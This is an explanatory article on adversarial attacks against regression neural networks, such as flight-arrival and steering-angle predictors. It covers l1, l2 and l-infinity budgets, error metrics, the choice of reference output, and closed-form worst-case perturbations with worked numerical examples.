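# Adversarial attacks on regression networks under l1, l2 and l-infinity constraints

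## What is an attack on a regression network, and how is its size measured?

A regression network is a neural network that outputs one or more real numbers, such as a house price, a steering angle or the temperature at every point of a grid. An adversarial attack on it is a small change to the input, deliberately chosen to move those numbers as far as possible. Most research on adversarial attacks concerns classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Nguyen and Raff (2018) found few works on regression in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, and Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) still described it as scarcely investigated in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*. The terminology is also unsettled, so two papers that report an "error under attack" may have measured different things.

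### The network and what the attacker knows

Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, trained a network that takes fourteen inputs about a flight and outputs a single number, a refined estimate of its arrival time. Ten inputs are continuous: speed, flight distance, departure delay, an initial arrival estimate, and the latitude, longitude and altitude of the origin and of the destination. The other four are categorical: arrival slot, departure slot, aircraft category and airline. An attacker who shifts several inputs at once, each by an amount that could pass for measurement error, can move the estimate much further than random errors of the same size would.

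Write $T$ for the network, $x$ for its input and $e$ for the input perturbation, the vector that the attacker adds. The attacked output is then $T(x+e)$. To choose $e$ well, the attacker wants to know how the output responds to each input. For a network with one output, the gradient at $x$ holds exactly this information: it is the list of partial derivatives, one per input, and each entry is the rate at which the output changes when that input alone changes. If the entry for departure delay were 0.9 (an invented figure), one more minute of recorded delay would move the estimate by about 0.9 minutes. A network with several outputs has a gradient for each of them. The Jacobian, $J(x)$, is the matrix that has these gradients as its rows, and for a small perturbation

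$$T(x+e)\approx T(x)+J(x)\,e .$$

Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes these derivatives, but it needs the network's weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on driving networks, distinguishes this full access from grey-box access, where the attacker knows part of the network's structure and parameters, and black-box access, where the attacker knows none of them. Nguyen and Raff's white-box attacker also knows the training data.

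A real criminal probably wouldn't have the network's weights, but an engineer testing the network before release would. Gupta and colleagues intended their attack for this kind of testing. Other attacks don't need gradients. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) covers several of these on networks that replace a simulation of heat and coolant flow in a nuclear plant.

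### Three ways to measure an input change

The word "small" needs a number behind it. A norm assigns a size to a vector, and the three norms in common use are

$$\|e\|_1=\sum_i |e_i|,\qquad \|e\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2},\qquad \|e\|_\infty=\max_i |e_i| .$$

The l1 norm of a perturbation $e$ is the sum of the absolute changes, the l2 norm is the Euclidean distance, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. All three are cases of $\|e\|_p=(\sum_i|e_i|^p)^{1/p}$, with l-infinity as the limit as $p$ goes to infinity. A perturbation that changes only one input, by 0.3, has size 0.3 in all three norms. One that changes nine inputs by 0.1 each has an l1 size of 0.9, an l2 size of 0.3 and an l-infinity size of 0.1.

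The budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. The perturbations within a budget of 1 form the unit ball of the norm, and the shape of this ball strongly affects what the attacker will do. With only two inputs, the ball can be drawn in a plane, with the change in one input on the horizontal axis and the change in the other on the vertical axis. The l1 ball is a diamond whose four corners lie on the axes at distance 1 from the centre. The l2 ball is a disc whose edge passes through the same four points. The l-infinity ball is the square with sides at +1 and −1, and it contains the disc, which contains the diamond.

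With ten inputs, like the continuous ones of the flight network, the l1 ball has 20 corners. At each one, a single input has changed by the full budget while the other nine are unchanged. The l-infinity ball has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ corners, where all ten inputs have changed by the full budget, each either up or down. The l2 ball has no corners. The balls also differ more in extent as the number of inputs grows. For a budget of 1, a corner of the ten-dimensional l-infinity ball has an l2 size of $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$ and an l1 size of 10. A budget of 0.1 therefore allows different perturbations in each norm, so a larger effect under l-infinity at the same ε is unsurprising.

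Each norm models a different limit on the attacker. An l1 budget limits the total change, which the attacker can spread across many inputs or concentrate on a few. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, observe that the resulting perturbations tend to have only a few non-zero entries, and they connect this with attacks that alter a single pixel. Some papers instead limit the number of altered inputs, written $\ell_0$, which is not a proper norm and does not by itself limit how far those inputs move. An l-infinity budget caps the change to each input separately, which suits a set of sensors that may each be off by up to their tolerance. The l2 budget corresponds least clearly to a particular kind of attack, but it is the usual measure of distance, favours no particular input or direction, and is convenient to compute with.

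In image work, a norm substitutes for human judgment. Balda and colleagues start with the ideal constraint, which is that an "oracle classifier" representing a human observer must still assign the original label to the changed picture. Since nobody has that classifier, they instead bound the norm of the change, $\|e\|_p$. A row of flight data has no such observer to deceive, so the norm has to represent something else, perhaps plausible measurement error or the limits of what an intruder can edit. It does this poorly for categorical inputs. Gupta and colleagues point out that changing an unordered categorical input alters the content of the record so much that a check would easily detect it, and in some of their experiments they left such inputs unchanged.

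### Why the inputs need a common scale

All three norms compare or add the entries of $e$ as if they were in the same unit, but the flight inputs have different units. A change of 1 in latitude is about 111 kilometres on the ground, a change of 1 in flight distance is one kilometre (or one nautical mile), and a change of 1 in departure delay is one minute. With raw inputs, a single budget would be very large for one variable and negligible for another, and the "worst" perturbation would mostly reflect the choice of units.

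The remedy is to standardise: subtract each input's mean over the data and divide by its standard deviation, so that a change of 1 always means one standard deviation. If departure delays had a standard deviation of 20 minutes and flight distances one of 800 kilometres (again invented figures), an l-infinity budget of 0.1 would let the attacker move the delay by 2 minutes and the distance by 80 kilometres. Nguyen and Raff normalised their inputs with statistics from the training set and gave the attacker an l-infinity budget of 0.1. Gupta and colleagues also build the scaling into the definition of the budget. Their constraint is

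$$\|\Sigma^{-1/2}e\|_p\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is typically the covariance matrix of the inputs. If $\Sigma$ is diagonal, this amounts to division by the standard deviations. With the full matrix and $p=2$, the ball becomes a tilted ellipsoid, and a change that respects the usual correlations uses up less of the budget. Flight distance and the initial arrival estimate rise together in the data, for instance, so a perturbation that raises both is "smaller" than one that raises the distance and lowers the estimate.

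Pixels already share one scale, so image studies can use the raw values. This is one reason why a budget chosen for one kind of data does not carry over to another. For the same one-step attack, Yu and colleagues used a budget of 1/255 (one brightness level out of 255) on images and 0.1 on tabular data.

Even when inputs are standardised, an attack can produce records that could not occur in real data. Nguyen and Raff tested a malware data set with 482 variables in which 88.63% of the entries are zero. Their attacker could change any variable, so an attacked record could have small non-zero values in hundreds of places where real records have zeros. A norm ball around $x$ contains such records as well as plausible ones, and the attack selects whichever changes the output most.

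### The attack problem

With these pieces the general problem takes one line:

$$\max_{e}\ \|T(x+e)-r\|_q\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|e\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

The input norm has index $p$, the output norm has index $q$, and $r$ is the reference output from which the deviation is measured. Gupta and colleagues state the problem in essentially this form. They note that a worst perturbation always exists, because the usual networks are continuous and the ball is closed and bounded, though there may be more than one. It is hard to find because $T$ is a complicated nonlinear function, the task is to maximise a norm rather than minimise one, and the l1 and l-infinity output norms add further points where the objective is not differentiable.

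The choice of $q$ matters only when a network has several outputs, since every norm of a single number is its absolute value. Gupta and colleagues justify l1 and l2 as output norms by their use as loss functions in training, and l-infinity by its popularity in reliability work, where one very wrong output may be enough to cause an accident. The scaling problem also applies to outputs, since they can have different units. The driving networks in *UniAda* output a steering angle and an acceleration, so a single norm over the pair would depend on how one weighs degrees against the unit of acceleration. Zhang and colleagues adjust the weights of the two objectives during the attack and report the deviations in steering and speed separately.

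Gupta and colleagues call an attack with $p=q=1$ an "l1 attack", whereas most papers name an attack after the input norm alone. All four of their test networks have one output, so the two conventions coincide in their results.

Some papers instead look for the smallest input perturbation that achieves a given deviation. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), on networks that estimate a quantity from brain recordings, minimises the l2 size of the change needed to raise the output to at least $t$ above the true value. Other attacks push the prediction in a chosen direction or towards a chosen value. Zhang and colleagues, for example, increase the steering angle so that the car turns right. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), which treats linear models rather than networks, the attacker picks a target value, and the score is the remaining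 distance between the prediction and that target. On a set of Californian house prices, an attack of intensity 0.2 cut this distance from 2.27 to 0.36. Unlike in almost all other work, a lower score here means a stronger attack.

### Success without a decision boundary

A classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. An attack succeeds when it moves the input across the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two top scores tie. Balda and colleagues stress that even a big change in the scores achieves nothing if the input stays on the same side. They also show that, for a classifier replaced by its linear approximation at $x$, no attack can change the label with a budget below a certain minimum. This minimum grows with the top label's lead in score and shrinks as the scores become steeper.

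Regression has, in their phrase, "no natural margin". Wherever the gradient is non-zero, even a tiny budget produces some deviation, so the question is how much. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019), a paper on ensembles of decision trees, defines a classifier's robustness at a given input using one number, the input budget $\varepsilon$. For regression models, it adds a tolerance $\delta$ for the output.

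The mathematics does not determine $\delta$, so researchers have to choose it. Many papers avoid the choice by reporting the deviation itself, while others set a threshold and count successes. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) calls the limit of acceptable error the "adversarial threshold", and an attack succeeds when it moves the prediction further than that from the original one. The study of nuclear simulations uses a threshold of 30%. For *UniAda*, Zhang and colleagues used four thresholds for each objective. With the steering threshold at 3.5 degrees, their attack succeeded on 96.3% of images.

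A success rate of this kind depends on its threshold and leaves out how far the output moved past it. With a threshold of 3.5 degrees, a 4-degree change in steering angle and a 29-degree change each count as one success. Reporting the rate at several thresholds helps, because it shows how quickly the rate falls as the threshold rises, and including the average deviation helps more.

*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), an early paper, scores attacks on networks that predict a steering angle in two ways. It first converts the angle into three classes: right if it is above a positive threshold, left if it is below a negative one, and straight otherwise. It then returns to the original regression task and scores attacks by squared error. The class version counts a shift from just below the positive threshold to just above it as a full success, even though the steering barely changes, but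 ignores a shift from a gentle right turn to a violent one.

When the network's outputs influence its later inputs, as in simulated driving, two runs can drift apart without any attack, so even a threshold on the raw deviation is unreliable. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which studies driving models that also produce written reasoning, therefore subtracts the deviation already present in the undisturbed run. The attack succeeds only if the average excess stays above the threshold over a window of consecutive steps, so a momentary spike does not count.

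### Deviation from what?

The reference output $r$ in the attack problem can be the clean prediction $T(x)$, the recorded target $y$, or the true response to the changed input. These choices can give different measurements of the attack's effect, and papers do not always specify which one they use.

Deviation from the clean prediction can always be measured, and it isolates the effect of the perturbation. If the network was 8 minutes wrong before the attack and 10 minutes wrong after it, in the same direction, the deviation is 2 minutes. Zhang and colleagues define their attack problem this way. Balda and colleagues use the clean prediction in place of the correct output for networks that colour black-and-white pictures, because the correct colours are generally unknown. Attacks that follow the gradient of the squared deviation cannot start at $e=0$, because the squared deviation is at its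 minimum there and its gradient is zero. Balda and colleagues therefore start from a random point nearby.

When the effect of an attack is measured from the recorded target, it includes the network's own error, so the direction of the attack matters. Suppose the estimate is 3 minutes too late and the attacker can shift it by 10 minutes either way. Both shifts are equally effective when measured from the clean prediction, but the later estimate is 13 minutes from the target and the earlier one only 7. Gupta and colleagues used the target where it was available because they wanted a method that still works on a network of modest accuracy. The paper on brain recordings is inconsistent, since its stated condition measures the shift from the true value while the loss function in its algorithm measures it from the clean prediction. The difference is slight for an accurate network.

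An attacker who measures error from the target must know the target, which nobody does for a flight still in the air. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, make this point about most of the literature and instead measure from the value of the true function at the original input, which excludes the random noise in a recorded target. They also show that the different measures are more closely related than they seem. The average worst-case squared error against the true function always lies between one fifth of and twice the sum of two terms: the network's ordinary squared error minus the part due to noise, and the worst squared change from the clean prediction. A model is therefore safe by Peng and Yang's measure if and only if it is accurate on clean inputs and its predictions change little under attack.

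The true response to the changed input is the hardest of the three to obtain. Nguyen and Raff argue for using it because the correct answer in regression usually changes with the input, so a change in the network's output is not by itself an error. A flight that leaves two minutes later will, other things being equal, arrive about two minutes later, and a network whose estimate moves by two minutes is right. In classification, a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a cat, so the output should not change.

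For example, suppose the true function is $f(x)=2x$, so the correct answer at $x=3$ is 6. Three models all output 6 at that point. The first has slope 2 and matches the true function everywhere, the second has slope 5 and outputs $5x-9$, and the third is flat and outputs 6 for every input. The attacker may move $x$ by 0.1, say to 3.1, where the true answer is 6.2.

| Model | Output at 3.1 | Change from clean prediction | Error against recorded target (6) | Error against true response (6.2) |
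|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 2 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Slope 5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Flat | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

If an attack's size is measured by the change from the clean prediction, or by the error against the recorded target, the perfect model looks vulnerable and the flat one looks immune. Nguyen and Raff note that a constant function leaves no room for attack but is useless. A method that only makes a network less sensitive can push its slope below the true one, which makes the model worse.

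Which yardstick is right depends, I would argue the literature implies, on what the perturbation is supposed to be.

Falsifying the record does not delay the aircraft, so the correct answer stays the same and any change in the estimate is an error. If the input really changed, the correct answer changed too, and the error is only the difference between the estimate and the new correct answer.

Even a perfect model makes errors when its readings are falsified. In the example, a reading of 3.1 may come from a true 3.0 or a true 3.2, with correct answers 6.0 and 6.4. The best compromise is to output 6.2, which is off by 0.2 in either case. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024) proves the general version: the best possible prediction is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values of the true function within the attack's reach, and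 the unavoidable loss is proportional to how much the function varies there. The flat model has a smaller error than this at $x=3$ only because it is badly wrong elsewhere, such as at $x=5$, where it still outputs 6 and the correct answer is 10.

The same ambiguity arises in classification theory. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) lists some definitions that require the original label and others that require the true label of the perturbed input. Several of these definitions agree when no allowed perturbation changes the true label, but in regression that condition fails wherever the true function has a nonzero slope. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* (2022) compares predictions with the original label, and mentions that they could instead be compared with the output of the best available function at the perturbed input.

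In practice, nearly everyone keeps the original target. Nguyen and Raff do so in their experiments, but acknowledge in a footnote that the assumption of an unchanged true response is not strictly true. They have no access to the function that generated the data. For their defence, they estimate how much change is legitimate from the difference between a training example's target and that of its nearest neighbour. For simulation networks, a numerical solver can compute the true response.

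### The error metrics

Gupta and colleagues define three metrics over a test set of $K$ examples, where $e_k$ is the perturbation for example $k$. The error against the target is

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|T(x_k+e_k)-y_k\|_q ,$$

and the fooling error, the mean change from the clean prediction, is

$$E=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|T(x_k+e_k)-T(x_k)\|_q .$$

On the flight data, with an l2 budget of 0.1, the error against the target rose from 0.0092 without an attack to 0.0209 with one. The fooling error was 0.0118, almost exactly equal to this increase, so nearly every perturbation pushed the estimate further from the target.

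Their symmetric percentage error compares the attacked error $a_k=\|T(x_k+e_k)-y_k\|_q$ with the clean error $b_k=\|T(x_k)-y_k\|_q$:

$$\text{SMAPE}=\frac{2}{K_+}\sum_{k:\,a_k>b_k}\frac{a_k-b_k}{a_k+b_k} .$$

The symmetric percentage error runs from 0 to 2, and an example whose error triples contributes exactly 1. The sum covers only the $K_+$ examples on which the error grew, which makes weak attacks look stronger than they are. On a data set of red wine ratings, random Gaussian noise of size 0.1 barely changed the average error (0.46 against 0.47), yet it scored 0.34 on this metric. The real attack raised the error to 0.58 and scored 0.41. Judged by this metric alone, noise would appear to account for most of the damage.

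Nguyen and Raff report mean squared error against the target, which gives more weight to large deviations and has squared units. Their stronger attack more than tripled this error for their undefended network on Boston house prices, from 14.7 to 48.9. The square roots are about 3.8 and 7.0 thousand dollars, so the typical error nearly doubled. Yu and colleagues report the root mean squared error directly. All of these measures average over test examples, so they can be modest even when a few deviations are very large.

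### Output perturbation and direct output perturbation

Balda and colleagues use "output perturbation" for the change in output caused by an input perturbation, a usage from sensitivity analysis in signal processing. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) derives it by following the disturbance through the network layer by layer. In the notation above, the output perturbation is $T(x+e)-T(x)$, and the attacker controls it only through $e$.

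The same term can also describe editing the output values themselves, either the recorded arrival times from which a network learns or the estimate on its way from the network to the control room. A clearer name for this is direct output perturbation. Peng and Yang make a related distinction between attacks on future inputs and poisoning attacks, which alter the training data. For a direct output perturbation, the norms measure the edit to the targets or predictions, and the input budget does not apply. An edited prediction differs from the clean one by exactly the size of the edit, whatever the network's gradient, but its error against the target also depends on how wrong the clean prediction was. An edited training target has no effect until someone trains a network on it.

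## What is the strongest small input change when there is one output?

With one output, the Jacobian shrinks to a single row, the gradient $g$, and the linear approximation becomes

$$T(x+e)\approx T(x)+g\cdot e,\qquad g\cdot e=\sum_i g_i\,e_i .$$

The attacker now has to maximize $g\cdot e$ subject to $\|e\|_p\le\varepsilon$, which is much easier than the general problem and has an exact solution in every norm. The solution is a first-order attack, computed from the derivatives at $x$ as if the network were linear there. With a single output, the choice of output norm makes no difference.

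Take a network with four standardised inputs and the gradient $g=(4,-2,2,-1)$ at some point $x$. The numbers are invented, but a network that has them is easy to build. As *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* shows, the Jacobian is the product of the network's weight matrices, interleaved with diagonal matrices that hold the slope of each unit's activation function. For ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and otherwise output zero, that slope is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. Suppose two hidden units are active at $x$, one with input weights $(1,-1,1,0)$ and output weight 2, the other with input weights $(2,0,0,-1)$ and output weight 1. Then

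$$g=2\,(1,-1,1,0)+1\,(2,0,0,-1)=(4,-2,2,-1).$$

Inactive units contribute nothing, at least until a perturbation is large enough to switch them on.

### The dual norm sets the limit

The dual norm of $g$ is the largest inner product that $g$ can have with a vector of unit size:

$$\|g\|_p^{*}=\max_{\|u\|_p\le 1}\, g\cdot u .$$

Any perturbation within the budget is $\varepsilon$ times such a vector $u$, so it follows almost directly from the definition of the dual norm that the largest change in the linearised output is $\varepsilon\|g\|_p^{*}$. The dual norm is the $\ell_{p^*}$ norm, where $1/p+1/p^*=1$, though this takes some proof. The largest change is therefore $\varepsilon$ times the l-infinity norm of the gradient for an l1 budget, its l1 norm for an l-infinity budget, and its l2 norm for an l2 budget.

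The proof rests on Hölder's inequality,

$$|g\cdot e|\le \|g\|_{p^*}\,\|e\|_p .$$

For an l1 budget it takes one line. Replace every $|g_i|$ by the largest of them, and

$$|g\cdot e|\le\sum_i|g_i||e_i|\le\Big(\max_i|g_i|\Big)\sum_i|e_i|=\|g\|_\infty\|e\|_1 .$$

Swapping the roles of $g$ and $e$ proves the l-infinity case. For every $p$ in between, first rescale both vectors so that $\|e\|_p=1$ and $\|g\|_{p^*}=1$. Young's inequality says that $ab\le a^p/p+b^{p^*}/p^*$ for any non-negative numbers $a$ and $b$. (With $p=2$ this is just $(a-b)^2\ge 0$ rearranged.) Apply it to each product $|e_i||g_i|$ and add up:

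$$\sum_i|e_i||g_i|\le\frac1p\sum_i|e_i|^p+\frac1{p^*}\sum_i|g_i|^{p^*}=\frac1p+\frac1{p^*}=1 .$$

Undoing the rescaling gives Hölder's inequality.

This is only an upper limit so far, and the attacker needs a perturbation that reaches it. Young's inequality becomes an equality when $a^p=b^{p^*}$, which here means that $|e_i|$ is proportional to $|g_i|^{p^*-1}$. Each $e_i$ must also have the same sign as $g_i$, so that no term subtracts from the total. Scaling the vector to use the whole budget yields

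$$e_i=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{|g_i|^{\,p^*-1}}{\|g\|_{p^*}^{\,p^*-1}} .$$

Balda and colleagues give this formula with a minus sign because they want to reduce the lead of a classifier's chosen class over the others. The limit is exact for an ordinary linear regression, where $g$ is the vector of coefficients, but for a network it applies only to the linear approximation.

### The attack in each norm

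Under an l1 budget, the attacker uses the whole budget on the input with the largest $|g_i|$ and moves it in the direction of its gradient. If two inputs tie for the largest, any split between them works equally well. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) includes a criterion that changing only one input fits well, which is that an ideal attack on a data record should alter as few variables as possible.

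Under an l2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient, $e=\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, so every input moves in proportion to its influence. Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker uses $e=\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(g)$, which moves every input with a nonzero gradient up or down by the full budget, however small its influence. Changing an input with zero gradient has no first-order effect, and Gupta and colleagues leave such inputs unchanged. Applied to the gradient of a training loss, the sign rule is the fast gradient sign method.

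The shapes of the unit balls explain these answers. With two inputs, the perturbations that produce a given change in the linearised output lie on a straight line perpendicular to $g$. The change grows as this line moves outwards, so the strongest perturbation is where the line last touches the ball. On the diamond and the square this is a corner, unless the line is parallel to a side. On the disc it is the point in the direction of $g$. Other values of $p$ fall between these cases. With $p=4/3$, for example, $p^*=4$ and the inputs in the example move in proportion to the cubes of the entries of $g$, in the ratio 64 to 8 to 8 to 1, which is close to the single-input attack.

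With a budget of 0.1, the example gives:

| Budget | Perturbation $e$ | Dual norm of $g$ | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.4 |
| l2 | (0.08, −0.04, 0.04, −0.02) | 5 | 0.5 |
| l-infinity | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 9 | 0.9 |

The l2 attack moves the first input slightly less than the l1 attack does, which reduces the output change by 0.08, but moving the other three inputs adds 0.18. The l-infinity attack moves the first input by the full 0.1 and adds another 0.5 by moving the other three, because its budget limits each input separately. These figures don't rank the norms, because the same budget allows different changes under each one.

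### The smallest change that moves the output by a set amount

An engineer may want to know how much input error it takes to move the prediction by an amount that matters. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020), a study of driving networks, defines an attack on a regression model as an input change that moves the output by at least a chosen amount $\theta$. In the linear approximation, finding the smallest such change means minimising $\|e\|_p$ subject to $g\cdot e=\theta$.

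Hölder's inequality answers this too. Any perturbation that meets the condition satisfies $\theta\le\|g\|_{p^*}\|e\|_p$, so its size is at least

$$\varepsilon_{\min}=\frac{\theta}{\|g\|_{p^*}} .$$

The strongest attack with exactly this budget moves the output by $\theta$, so the minimum is within reach. Putting $\varepsilon_{\min}$ into the earlier formula gives the vector:

$$e_i=\theta\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{|g_i|^{\,p^*-1}}{\|g\|_{p^*}^{\,p^*}} .$$

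For $\theta=0.45$ in the example:

| Norm | Smallest size | Perturbation $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.45/4 = 0.1125 | (0.1125, 0, 0, 0) |
| l2 | 0.45/5 = 0.09 | (0.072, −0.036, 0.036, −0.018) |
| l-infinity | 0.45/9 = 0.05 | (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05) |

All three vectors have the same effect. The third is more likely to pass a check that each reading is within tolerance, and the first is more likely to pass a check that counts how many entries differ from a backup copy.

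The exponent in the denominator is $p^*$ here and $p^*-1$ in the fixed-budget attack. Balda and colleagues print $p^*-1$ in their closed form for the minimum-size problem. This appears to be a misprint, because it conflicts with their own correct theorem on the minimum size and meets the constraint exactly only if the dual norm of the gradient is 1. In the example, their l2 version would give $(0.36,-0.18,0.18,-0.09)$, which is five times as large as necessary and moves the output by 2.25, five times the intended amount. If the dual norm were below 1, the perturbation would change the output by less than intended.

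*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the correct exponent. The paper studies the smallest input change that flips a classifier's label. For a linear classifier with two labels, the size of this change is the distance from the input to the surface where the score is zero. In regression, the corresponding surface is the set of inputs where the output equals $T(x)+\theta$, and the same formula gives the distance to it.

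They also use the average minimum size, divided by the size of the input, as a robustness score for the whole classifier. A regression version could average $\theta/\|g\|_{p^*}$ over a test set, which needs only one gradient per example. But at a point where the gradient has an l2 length of 0.01, the formula gives a smallest l2 change of 45 standard deviations for $\theta=0.45$. The linear approximation is unreliable at that distance, and a few such points could dominate the average, so a median would be safer.

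### Whether to push up or down

The formulas above raise the output. Reversing every sign lowers it by the same amount. If the attacker measures error from a recorded target $y$, the better direction depends on the network's current error, $b=T(x)-y$. Write $s=\varepsilon\|g\|_{p^*}$ for the size of the push. The attacker should follow the sign of $b$, which gives an error of

$$|b|+s .$$

If the network already predicts too high, push it higher.

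Pushing the prediction in the wrong direction can leave the size of the error unchanged. If the clean prediction in the example is 0.2 above the target, an l1 attack that lowers it by 0.4 puts it 0.2 below, so the absolute error is still 0.2.

Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022), in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, prove this rule for squared error in linear regression under any norm, including norms outside the $p$ family. If the current error is zero, either sign will do. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, state the resulting worst case: the mean squared error under attack is the average of $(|b|+s)^2$ over the data. Expanding the square shows something about this metric:

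$$(|b|+s)^2=b^2+2|b|s+s^2 .$$

Because of the middle term, the same push adds more squared error where the model was already wrong. An l2 push of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error of a perfect prediction, but 0.45 to that of a prediction that was off by 0.2. The same attack can therefore increase mean squared error by different amounts in two networks with identical gradients, because one was less accurate before the attack.

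An attacker who follows the gradient of the squared error automatically gets the right direction. With one output, that gradient is $2b\,g$, so a negative error $b$ flips every sign in $g$. The size of a nonzero $b$ has no effect because the closed-form attacks depend only on the gradient's direction. When $b=0$, the gradient of the squared error is zero, so it is simpler to use the output's gradient $g$ and try both signs.

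Gupta and colleagues always run the actual network on both $x+e$ and $x-e$ and keep whichever result lies further from the reference output. This comparison uses no approximation, so it picks the stronger direction even when the network's curvature makes the two differ.

### Weighting the budget by the covariance

A change of variable turns the covariance-weighted budget of Gupta and colleagues, $\|\Sigma^{-1/2}e\|_p\le\varepsilon$, into the problem already solved. Write $e=\varepsilon\Sigma^{1/2}e'$, where $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix whose square is $\Sigma$. The budget then says only that $\|e'\|_p\le 1$, and the change in the output is

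$$g\cdot e=\varepsilon\,(\Sigma^{1/2}g)\cdot e' .$$

The attacker applies the same closed forms to $\Sigma^{1/2}g$ instead of $g$, then converts the answer back to the original input coordinates. The largest output change is $\varepsilon\|\Sigma^{1/2}g\|_{p^*}$.

If $\Sigma$ is diagonal, each gradient entry is multiplied by the standard deviation of its input. Suppose a flight network's estimate rises by 0.01 minutes per kilometre of distance and by 0.3 minutes per minute of departure delay. With standard deviations of 800 kilometres and 20 minutes, the scaled entries are 8 for distance and 6 for delay, so the l1 attack changes the distance.

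Correlations have a stranger effect. Return to the four standardised inputs, and suppose that the first two have a correlation of 0.8 while the others are uncorrelated. The plain l2 attack raises the first input and lowers the second, which goes against the data. For $p=2$ the weighted attack is

$$e=\varepsilon\,\frac{\Sigma g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}\Sigma g}}\approx(0.069,\;0.034,\;0.057,\;-0.029).$$

The strongest perturbation under the weighted limit raises the second input, even though that moves the output the wrong way. The two inputs often rise together in the data, so raising both allows a larger change to the first input within the same limit. The output change falls from 0.5 to 0.35. The original l2 perturbation has a weighted size of about 0.196, nearly twice the limit. With a correlation of −0.8, the gradient direction matches how the inputs usually vary together, and the output change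 grows to 0.61.

If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $g^{\top}\Sigma g$ is the variance of the linearised output across the data. A weighted l2 attack with a budget of 0.1 then moves the linearised output by a tenth of its standard deviation.

For $p=2$, the weighted size $\|\Sigma^{-1/2}e\|_2$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the original and the perturbed input. This is a standard measure of how unusual a difference is, given the spread and correlations of the data. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* uses it to judge attacks.

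With the other two norms, the budget no longer has a simple interpretation when the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is full. The l1 attack still changes only one entry of $e'$, but converting $e'$ back to the original inputs spreads that change across correlated inputs. In the example, the attack raises the first input by 0.089 and the second by 0.045. A diagonal $\Sigma$ keeps the change in one input, so it suits an l1 attacker who can edit only one field.

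The weights can also be based on something other than the spread of the data. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021), which uses attacks to train more robust models, gives each input its own radius. In one version, inputs that correlate more strongly with the target get a larger radius. This has little to do with plausible measurement error, since it lets the attacker change the most predictive inputs the most. In all of the paper's use cases, though, models trained with non-uniform radii withstood realistic attacks better than models trained with a uniform radius.

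### Attacking only some of the inputs

Some inputs may be off limits, like the categorical ones in the flight data. Suppose the first input in the example is off limits and the covariance plays no role. The attacker then deletes the first entry of the gradient and solves the problem for the remaining entries, $(-2,2,-1)$. Their l-infinity, l2 and l1 norms are 2, 3 and 5, so a budget of 0.1 gives output changes of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under the l1, l2 and l-infinity constraints, respectively.

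It is tempting to compute the attack on all four inputs and then set the forbidden change to zero. Gupta and colleagues warn that this is suboptimal, and the example shows by how much:

| Budget | Solve for all inputs, then zero the first | Output change | Solve for the last three inputs | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, −0.1, 0, 0) | 0.2 |
| l2 | (0, −0.04, 0.04, −0.02) | 0.18 | (0, −0.067, 0.067, −0.033) | 0.3 |
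| l-infinity | (0, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.5 | (0, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.5 |

Under l1, the attacker put the whole budget into an input whose change was then zeroed, so no perturbation remains. Under l2, the remaining perturbation points in the right direction but has size 0.06, so it should be scaled back up to 0.1. Under l-infinity, nothing is lost because each input has its own limit, regardless of how much the others change. The warning therefore does not apply to an l-infinity budget with a diagonal $\Sigma$. With a full covariance matrix, zeroing can also leave the perturbation pointing in the wrong direction.

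Gupta and colleagues implement the restriction with a diagonal matrix $D$ that has a 1 for each input under attack and a 0 for each of the others. They replace $\Sigma^{1/2}$ by $D\Sigma^{1/2}D$ and solve as before. With a diagonal $\Sigma$, this is the same as the method above. With correlated inputs, it changes how far the attacked inputs can move. For example, with the correlation of 0.8 from earlier and the first input held fixed, the original l2 constraint with a budget of 0.1 lets the second input move by at most 0.06, because the two inputs usually move together. The masked matrix allows 0.089. To keep the original limit for $p=2$, one can invert $\Sigma$, take the block for the inputs under attack, and use the inverse of that block as the new $\Sigma$.

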